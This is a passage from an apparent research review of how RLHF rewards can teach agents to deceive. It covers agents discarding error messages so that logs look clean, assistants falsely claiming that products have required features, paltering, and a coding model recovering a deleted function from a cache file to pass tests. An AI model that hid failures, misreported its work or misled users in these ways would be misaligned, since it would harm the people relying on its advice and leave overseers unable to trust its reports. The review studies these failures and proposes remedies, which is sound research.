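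1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. A success earns 10 and a failure 0, with a small penalty for invalid actions.
2. The same language model rereads the actions with the successful outcome added to its prompt, and calculates how probable each one now looks.
3. The training program divides each action's probability by the average for that attempt and limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.
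4. It multiplies the ratio by the final reward, discounted for distance from the end. After comparing the result with the rest of the group, it adds this to the usual score for the whole attempt.

Before discounting, each action in a successful attempt therefore gets 8 to 12 points of hindsight credit, while each action in a failed attempt gets 0. The rereading takes only 8.3% of training time because the model doesn't have to write anything new.

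Tan and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, where an agent buys products on a simulated website. They compared it with GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same credit, and with GiGPO, which uses shared states to compare attempts in more detail. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the success rates were:

| Tasks | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
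|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |

HCAPO improves on GRPO by a large margin but on GiGPO by at most one percentage point, which is less than the variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues also took the other methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. The agent trained with HCAPO did take fewer steps per WebShop attempt, averaging about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

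The credit is still approximate. The underlying theory divides an action's probability in hindsight by its probability beforehand, but HCAPO divides by the average over the attempt because the beforehand probability is hard to calculate for free-form text. A routine action that the model would have taken anyway can therefore earn extra credit. The model also sometimes undervalued preparatory actions, such as going somewhere or opening something. When Tan and colleagues averaged the credit of neighbouring steps to correct this, success on ALFWorld rose to 96.9% for the larger model but hardly changed for a smaller one.

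### Correcting a single step with a hint

Cursor's method for Composer 2.5 targets a step where the model could have done better, instead of trying to infer the step's contribution from the final reward. It adds a short hint to the text the model sees at that point. If the model called a missing tool, for example, the hint would list the tools that exist. The hint makes the wrong call less probable and a valid one more probable. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. This adjustment applies only to that turn, and training still uses the reward for the whole attempt.

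This solves the attribution problem for mistakes that are recognisable in the record of the attempt. Cursor used it for faults in coding style and communication as well as for bad tool calls. Cursor reports no separate figures for the effect of the hints, and it also trained Composer 2.5 on many more and harder tasks than its predecessor, so we can't tell from the model's overall improvement how much the hints helped.

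Hints don't correct flaws in the reward for the whole attempt. In some of Cursor's tasks, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and tests determined its reward. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such workarounds with separate monitoring tools.

### Accurate credit for an early measurement

Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps and writes fix X at step 40. The tests pass, and the attempt earns 10. A perfect version of HCAPO would trace the reward to step 40 and give that step more credit than the rest. The 24 points of later maintenance wouldn't affect any step's credit, because each step's credit is a multiple of the final reward, which doesn't include those points.

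Better attribution can even make the agent learn the wrong fix sooner. With the noise assumed at the start, it would take about 88 attempts with each fix to measure X's misleading 3-point lead with a standard error of 1.5. If step credit were exact, it would take only one attempt with each.

A hint could steer the agent towards fix Y, but only if the person writing it already expects the maintenance problem. In the case of the dismissed stomach pain, a hint to recommend a doctor would change exactly the sentence that needs changing, but the company has no reason to write one while its records show a satisfied user.

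## Feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of the result

Some consequences are missing from the reward because the evaluator can't see them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and gave feedback on how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp on video, and the evaluators rewarded it.

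When an agent runs commands on a computer, the user usually sees a summary or a log, not everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF learns from an evaluator with this kind of partial view.

### How good a result looks

In their model, each attempt at a task produces a history, which is the full sequence of states the environment passes through. Each history has a true return G. The evaluator doesn't see the history, only some observations of it, such as a log file. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to every history that could have produced it. The log is then worth the average return under that belief:

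value of a log = sum over histories of B(history | log) × G(history)

The evaluator compares two logs and usually prefers the more valuable one. If their values are V₁ and V₂, the probability of preferring the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂))),

where β measures how consistent the evaluator is. RLHF commonly assumes a formula like this because it can be run backwards. With β = 1, for example, an evaluator who prefers one log 73% of the time must value it about 1 point higher. Given enough comparisons, the learner can recover all the values except for a constant added to every one, and that constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

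Standard RLHF recovers the true returns if the evaluator sees everything. When the evaluator sees only part of a history, RLHF still treats the evaluator's judgment as a judgment of the whole history, so it assigns each history the value of its log. Lang and colleagues call this value G_obs. It measures how good a history looks to the evaluator, which can differ from its true return, G. Training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average G_obs, when it should maximise J, the policy's average G. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

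This imaginary evaluator is better than a real one in most respects, because they know exactly what they want and can average over thousands of possible histories. Their errors therefore come from missing information, not carelessness. The model assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so it excludes agents that report on their own work, such as a booking assistant that describes a failed booking as a success. It also does not cover what happens after a user acts on an answer, which *RLHS* (2025) treats as a separate problem.

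### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a single history, Lang and colleagues define two errors:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

At most one of E⁺ and E⁻ is above zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. A policy's errors are the averages of E⁺ and E⁻ over the histories it produces.

They then define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference's.

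A policy is "deceptive" here if it earns reward by giving the evaluator a false belief, whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention to deceive. Overjustification is less intuitive, because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

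The paper's main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the learner has unlimited comparisons from the evaluator described above. If one policy is best by J but not by J_obs, and another is best by J_obs but not by J, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof uses the gap J_obs − J. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the gap grows. The gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so it can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

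This argument applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, even if neither is perfect, so it also covers a single training step that raises J_obs and lowers J. The theorem doesn't establish how often that happens or how far J falls. Nor does it imply that overestimation is in itself a sign of bad training. Lang and colleagues construct one case where the best policy looks better than it is, and another where a bad policy looks worse than it is.

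### When hiding an error pays

Their first worked example is about installing software. An agent installs a graphics driver, which always works, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent has three options after the driver:

- install CUDA normally, so that the log shows either a success or an error
- install CUDA with an addition to the command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log
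- stop

The driver is worth 1 point, and a working CUDA installation is worth another 10. A visible failure subtracts 5 points, and a hidden one subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the evaluator minds the concealment.

Suppose the log mentions the driver and nothing else. Either the agent stopped, for a total of 1, or CUDA failed and the agent discarded the error, for a total of −4 − r. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to the hidden failure. The log is then worth

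(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A visible failure totals 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is more than −4, which means

h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, hiding earns a higher reward than not hiding until suspicion reaches 5/6, or about 83%. With r = 5 the threshold is 50%, and with r = 20 it is 20%. The chance that CUDA installs successfully doesn't appear in the formula, because the two ways of installing it differ only when the installation fails.

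The whole comparison looks like this if CUDA installs half the time and r = 1:

| Policy | True average return (J) | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

Even when the evaluator thinks a bare log is as likely as not to conceal a failure, training favors the policy that discards errors. Compared with the normal installation, this policy actually scores half a point lower but appears to score a full point higher. The sum of these differences, 1.5 points, is the policy's average overestimation error. The evaluator rewards the policy because a log that might conceal a failure looks better than one that certainly contains a failure.

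### When suspicion backfires

Making evaluators warier doesn't always lead to the best policy. At 90% suspicion the agent installs CUDA normally, even if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The best policy in that case is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But the evaluator can't tell an honest stop from a hidden failure, so at 90% suspicion it estimates the return from stopping as −4.4. A normal installation returns −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so training prefers it. This is called overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail only to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

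Less suspicion doesn't help, because below 83% the agent goes back to discarding errors. No level of suspicion trains the agent to stop. If it tries the installation and discards errors, a failure leaves the same bare log as stopping and a success is visible, so trying always looks better than stopping. Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF can't find the best policy here whenever the chance of installing CUDA successfully is above zero but below one third.

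In their second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. With the default settings, NumPy logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A "verbose" setting confirms success, but it fills the log with output that the evaluator would rather not read. Relative to stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r and a failure −1. This time let t be the evaluator's trust, the probability they give to a quiet success when the log mentions only Python. With even odds of success and r = 1:

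| Policy | True value | How it looks at 10% trust | How it looks at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When the evaluator's trust, t, is below 0.3, the agent scores best by installing NumPy with verbose output, which clutters the log. Above 0.3, it scores best by stopping without installing NumPy, because the evaluator gives it credit for an installation it never attempted. The two policies score equally at t = 0.3. Quiet installation is the best policy, but it never scores highest, because stopping produces the same log as a successful quiet installation without the risk of a visible error.

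Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on feedback from a simulated evaluator over a range of beliefs and penalties. The learned behaviour switched where the formula predicts in both the CUDA and NumPy examples, with four exceptions in the latter.

The incentive also extends to events that the agent didn't cause. In one of the paper's smaller examples, an agent sometimes starts in a bad state by chance. It passes up a later reward because collecting it would reveal the bad start.

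### Return functions that no feedback can separate

Standard RLHF fails in these examples partly because it treats the feedback as if the evaluator had seen everything. It could do better with information about the evaluator's beliefs. In the robot example, if the learning algorithm were told that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could credit grasping instead of hovering in front of the ball.

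Lang and colleagues worked out how much this would help if the learner knew the belief B exactly. The evaluator's choices depend only on the value of each log, which is an average over the histories that might have produced it. Any change to G that leaves all of these averages the same also leaves the feedback the same. Their second theorem states that the feedback determines G except for a constant and any such invisible change that could come from assigning rewards to states. They call the set of these changes the ambiguity and write it as

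ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here ker B is the set of return functions that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every log. Γ adds up the rewards of the states in a history to give its return, so im Γ is the set of return functions that some set of rewards can produce.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded errors. Suppose the evaluator finds the two cases equally likely. The true return is 11 in both. A second, hypothetical evaluator values a success at 21 if the agent was discarding errors and at 1 if it wasn't. The average is still 11, so both evaluators give identical feedback on every pair of logs. But with even odds of success and r = 1, the second evaluator would value discarding errors at 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and a normal installation at only −1.5. A learner that settled on those values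 would hide errors, and no number of further comparisons would correct it.

Unlike potential-based bonuses, then, these invisible changes can alter which policy is best.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity, although the evaluator also sees only part of what happens there, because the learner can work out the missing value from other logs. The evaluator can recognise a failed NumPy installation, both with and without Python, and an agent that stopped at once. From feedback on those logs, the learner can work out how much a failure lowers the value, and then the value of stopping after Python. It already knows the value of the bare log and the evaluator's trust, so it can solve for the value of a quiet success. This works as long as the trust isn't exactly 0 or 100%.

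### Modelling the evaluator's belief

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that is given the evaluator's belief, in four settings with r = 1.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | With the belief modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Discards errors | Discards errors | Installs normally |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Installs normally | Stops | Stops |
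| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Uses verbose output | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Modelling the evaluator's belief found the best policy in three of four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. The one failure, in a CUDA case, comes from ambiguity in the feedback. The other CUDA case is also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck, so the theory fully explains only the two NumPy results. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than standard RLHF does.

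The experiment also tested a very easy case. The environments had a handful of states, the evaluator was simulated, and the learner received the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and beliefs. Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

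A bigger difficulty is that people looking at a log don't assign probabilities to every possible history of the computer. Lang and Forré therefore replace histories with features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and represent a belief as a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The ambiguity then disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. A developer would rarely know which features an evaluator uses, so they suggest building the belief model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. They have not yet tested this proposal in experiments.

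*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that belief states specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks, where agents act and write in free-form language. Li and colleagues add a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of what the agent did, so that they don't have to guess what the evaluator believes. The monitor writes a critique, a fixed verifier checks it against the record, and the agent loses reward for any deception the verifier confirms. They prove that deception no longer raises the agent's expected reward if the verifier's errors are small enough and the expected penalty is larger than what the deception adds to the agent's apparent score.

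In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It seems more practical for agents, because the commands an agent ran would normally still show that it had discarded an error message. The method can't detect anything that the record doesn't contain.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

If an agent always discards its errors, a sensible evaluator should eventually learn that a log without errors doesn't mean none occurred. Lang and colleagues prove a version of this for an evaluator who knows the exact policy, understands the environment and updates their beliefs correctly. In that case J_obs equals J for every policy, so training on appearances is the same as training on the truth.

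In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA and always discards errors will read a bare log as a certain failure, worth −5. The evaluator then estimates the policy's return as 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, which is correct. An evaluator who knows that the agent always stops will read the same log as an honest stop, worth 1, which is also correct. An evaluator with correct beliefs about the policy can still misjudge a single history, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out over all the histories the policy produces. Such an evaluator could even calculate the policy's average return without seeing a log.

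Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and for RLHF that seems right, because no rater can predict what a large language model will do in every situation. Even with an excellent rater, the same bare log has to score −5 for one policy and 1 for another, but a reward model that receives only the log gives it one score for both. That score usually comes from comparisons that people made before the latest round of training, so it reflects their beliefs about an older policy.

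Developers can narrow the gap by collecting fresh comparisons and telling raters about known tricks. In the CUDA example with even odds, a warning that raises their suspicion above 83% would be enough. The warning would also make honest stops look worse, which is why the agent with a 10% chance of success attempted hopeless installations.

### Turner's argument about rewards on observations

*What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (Turner, 2019) argues that even a perfect judge can't reliably score an agent from single camera images, because many different situations produce the same image. A black image might mean that the lights are off or that something terrible has happened. If a designer rewards blue pixels, hoping the agent will collect blue objects, an agent with enough options will score higher by showing itself a solid blue image forever. Turner concludes that if an agent is farsighted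 and capable but can't see the whole world, there may be no way to reward single observations so that the highest-scoring policies mostly do what we want.

According to the post, the problem doesn't arise if the environment is fully observable, and it is less serious if the observations are rich. Turner also made an exception for methods in which people judge whole sequences of observations, as they do in RLHF. These sequences contain more information, since a video of the agent painting over its camera would show why the picture was blue.

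But judging whole sequences helps only if the sequences differ. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, A, B and C, where C is best. B and C lead to outcomes that look identical, except that C occasionally produces the outcome of A instead. If the learned reward is higher for the appearance that B and C share, B scores highest because it always produces that appearance. If the reward is higher for the appearance of A, A scores highest. So no feedback from the evaluator can train the system to choose C over both A and B.

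Turner later withdrew the 2019 post because it treats a reward function as a specification of the system's goal. Turner now thinks of rewards as strengthening some of a system's tendencies during training and weakening others. On this view, what the best possible policy for a reward would do matters less, because training may never produce that policy.

This is a fair criticism of arguments about perfect optimisers, including the part of Lang and colleagues' theorem that concerns the best-looking policy. A model that never tries discarding errors during training can't be rewarded for it. But if two outcomes look identical to the evaluator, the reward still can't strengthen the tendency that leads to one while weakening the tendency that leads to the other. The proof about deceptive inflation and overjustification also holds for any pair of policies, so it applies to any change training makes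 that improves how the result looks but makes the result itself worse.

### An experiment with evaluators short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show this happening in ordinary RLHF, in an experiment with real people. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both long out of date. One answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

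The two question-answering versions used different reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgements of this task. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
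|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

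Lang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for something like deceptive inflation, although it didn't involve partial observability in the strict sense. The evaluators could see the whole text and could have found the errors with more time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the earlier paper shows what ordinary RLHF does. They found in the code that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the text that the questions were about. The model in training received only the beginning of it, which in 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. The model could hardly have learned to answer correctly, so the main thing it could improve was its persuasiveness.

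They then repeated the training for the general reward, but gave both models the full text, used a newer language model, and added a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still didn't appear, so the missing text can't fully explain that pattern.

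Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also didn't retrain the models for the task-specific reward or for programming, where the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that they had deliberately limited the information to imitate people who can't check a long text, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

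A reward model that can't see the text is an evaluator that sees only part of the result, whether or not the omission was deliberate. The original question-answering result therefore fits Lang and colleagues' theory quite well, but it is weak evidence about developers who give their evaluators the full material. The programming result has fewer known problems, but it comes from one small model and ten students, and Chandna and colleagues did not test it with their corrections.

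## Rating advice before its results are known

Even an evaluator with the full material can misjudge advice, because its value depends on what the person does with it and what happens afterwards. A rating at the end of the conversation is therefore a forecast, and much of the information behind it came from the assistant. The person with the stomach pain gave a thumbs-up because they expected the pain to pass, after the assistant told them it was probably caused by diet.

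An assistant can raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the person more optimistic. Training rewards both, so errors in these early ratings don't average out like random noise.

Asking evaluators to think further ahead doesn't solve this. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked advice once by what the person would most want now and once by what would help the person make progress. Both rankings are still predictions, as acknowledged in the study.

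### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is a study by five researchers at Princeton University that puts the problem in mathematical form. A conversation ends, and the user then acts for N more steps. The user's utility is the discounted sum of the rewards from those steps. It depends on the user's state of mind after the conversation, z, and on the actual state of the world, s, such as which features a television has. Let EU(s, z) be the expected utility for a given s and z. The researchers average it in two ways:

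- foresight value: the average of EU(s, z) over possible states of the world, weighted by the user's own belief, b(s | z)
- hindsight value: the same average, weighted by the belief of a world model, P(s | w)

The world model is a program that predicts outcomes, here a language model, and w is the information it works from.

In the foresight value, the user's state of mind, z, affects both what the user does and what the user believes about the world. The effect on actions is legitimate, since advice is supposed to change decisions. The effect on the belief b(s | z) is unwanted, because an assistant can make the user more optimistic without improving anything. The hindsight value is also a prediction, despite its name. It keeps the effect on actions but uses a belief that doesn't depend on z, so the assistant's words can't change that belief.

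In the Princeton study, a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution gets a payoff of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying one without 8K. The payoff for buying one with 8K is the price of the cheapest 8K television divided by the price paid, so the best purchase gets 1.

Suppose that none of the three televisions on offer has 8K. After an honest answer, the shopper leaves with 0. If the assistant instead says that the cheapest one has 8K, and the shopper believes this with probability b, the shopper expects buying it to be worth

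b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1.

At b = 0.9, the shopper expects a utility of 0.8 but gets −1. A shopper who maximises expected utility buys whenever 2b − 1 is above 0. The false answer also has a higher foresight value than the honest one whenever this is true, so any lie convincing enough to cause the bad purchase also gets a better immediate rating than the truth.

### Training assistants on immediate ratings

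The Princeton researchers trained assistants to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario had three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant had the full list, in which some features were unspecified, and the user had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user. It talked to the assistants of two competing stores, chose one option or none, and picked the service it preferred. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons and used 10,000 to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models that are now long out of date.

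When the simulated user gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. With ordinary RLHF, the Llama-2-7B shopping assistant ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average true utility of −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0 on utility, so at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With direct preference optimisation, satisfaction was 0.95 and true utility was −0.51. The pattern was the same for restaurant and course advice.

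In one scenario, the shopper wanted the cheapest television with 8K. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not specified. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, and the shopper bought it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up that shares four authors with the first study, measured how often the trained models made such claims. They varied what the assistant knew about the requested feature of the cheapest product. For Llama-3-8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature was:

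| Feature in the assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each case made up a third of the scenarios. The assistant's information therefore supported about 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same features. After training, the models' claims were much less closely related to their answers. The models had mostly kept the information but no longer reported it reliably.

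Some kinds of reply harmed users more than outright falsehoods did. The follow-up also looked at paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After RLHF, paltering lowered the user's utility by an estimated 0.89 points, compared with 0.53 for an unsupported claim. Before RLHF, the estimates were 0.49 for paltering and 0.58 for an unsupported claim. A fact-checker who checks a reply sentence by sentence could miss a half-truth that becomes obvious once the user has made a bad purchase.

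An independent experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, using simulated customers' choices between pairs of pitches. Misrepresentation of products rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4% of pitches in one model, and from 2.3% to at most 2.6% in the other. The effect may have been smaller because training made only one pass over the winning pitches, and because the customers had no fixed requirement that a false claim could appear to meet.

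### Rating after a simulated outcome

The remedy in *RLHS* is to collect the rating later in the story, without waiting for real events:

1. The user talks to the assistant and makes a decision.
2. A world model simulates what follows, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K.
3. The evaluator considers both the conversation and the outcome, and then gives feedback.
4. Developers train the assistant on this feedback as they would in ordinary RLHF.

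An evaluator with partial hindsight learns only some of the facts, such as whether the purchased item was suitable, while one with oracle hindsight learns all of them. Partial hindsight was enough to raise the Llama-2-7B shopping assistant's true utility from −0.71 to 0.18.

The researchers then tested two Llama-3-8B shopping assistants on 200 people across 10 scenarios, with each person using one assistant in one scenario. Participants chose questions from a short menu, read replies the assistant had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

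| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two assistants by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the assistant trained on simulated hindsight, but not for the other. This makes sense because people can forecast their own satisfaction quite well when they have accurate information.

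Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on shopping alone, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

### When the simulator is wrong

The Princeton researchers argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. In the example where no television has 8K, suppose the simulator wrongly reports 8K in a share e of cases. A lie that leads to a purchase then earns, on average,

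e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1.

This is the earlier formula with e in place of b. The assistant can raise b by being more convincing, but it can't change e. If the simulator is wrong 30% of the time, the lie earns −0.4 and the honest answer earns 0, so training still favours honesty.

The researchers tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B. The trained assistant's true utility was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 it reached with the larger simulator but far above −0.71.

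But the argument fails if the simulator's errors are large enough. When e is above 0.5, the lie earns more than the honest answer, because the simulator overrates the television and the assistant gains whenever somebody buys it. Keeping the simulator independent removes the reward for making the evaluator too optimistic, but the assistant can still earn reward by misleading users into a choice that the simulator overrates. A simulator could be right about most products and still cause this problem for one kind.

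The paper's main theorem doesn't address simulator errors. It assumes that the evaluator sees N steps of outcomes and limits how much the remaining steps can matter to

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 50. A developer can therefore use it to decide how far ahead to simulate, but not to determine how accurate the simulation has to be.

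### Keeping the advice out of the simulation

The Princeton researchers suggest keeping the world model independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. This works for televisions, because the resolution of the chosen set doesn't depend on what anyone said about it. It is harder when the advice affects the outcome. If an assistant drafts a request for a pay rise, the manager's reaction depends on the wording, so the world model needs the draft in its prompt. A draft that sounds confident could make the model's prediction too optimistic, just as it could a person's.

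Older research on agents that interfere with their own feedback tried to separate that feedback more completely from the effects of the agent's actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), an agent independently selects one action to carry out and another to get feedback on. The feedback arrives before the agent acts, so an action that would corrupt the feedback can't improve its own score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a shortcut if it first pushes a person off a path into a river. It proposes scoring the agent as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them.

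Simulated hindsight treats the user's beliefs about the outcome similarly, but the separation is incomplete because the evaluator still considers the conversation. A flattering tone could therefore raise the rating even when it doesn't affect the simulated outcome.

Partial hindsight also leaves out the options the user didn't choose. In a failure case from the study, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant trained on partial hindsight said A was the only suitable one. The shopper bought A, which scores 770/950, or about 0.81, instead of 1. Learning that A had adjustable racks wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone who buys nothing after being told that no option is suitable would learn even less.

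The assistant could also change what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a reward uninfluenceable only if a person's preferences would develop the same way whatever the AI did. The shopping study met this condition by writing a fixed requirement into each scenario. A real assistant might persuade someone that they don't need 8K, and that person could be just as satisfied a year later. This might be good advice or manipulation, and the hindsight rating would be high either way.

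Using one model as both adviser and simulator carries another risk, because training the adviser could change the simulator. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied a language model that predicted the hazards of a robot's pushes with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occur in the given situation. The experiment trained the simulator directly and didn't involve advice, but its result is a good reason to run the simulation on a separate copy of the model that training doesn't change.

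### Simulated users and real ones

The method also relies on a simulated user to make decisions and give feedback. The Princeton researchers tested their simulated user in 10 scenarios with 30 people each. It preferred the same store as the majority in all 10, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but 10 scenarios is a small sample. A simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all 10 about once in twenty tries.

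*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) is less favourable to simulators. It compared 31 of them with 451 real people and found the simulated users too uniform, too cooperative and too reluctant to object to an agent's errors. If the shopping simulator was similarly trusting, training on immediate feedback may have rewarded lies that more sceptical people would have rejected. In the human study, though, real people still believed many of the lies.

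An agent can also learn to exploit its simulator. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent earned higher rewards but became less competent when it was trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little. More varied replies prevented this.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters to real users. They trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a language model only prompted to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58.1%. On a separate benchmark, the choice between these simulators made no significant difference for maths and coding but a large one for creative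 writing.

The Princeton study used the simpler kind of simulator and still found large gains with real people, probably because a shopper had only four possible decisions and a clear requirement. Suh and colleagues measured immediate preferences, so their result isn't direct evidence about hindsight, but it suggests that simulated users are less reliable when the advice is more open-ended.

### Advice with uncertain or rare outcomes

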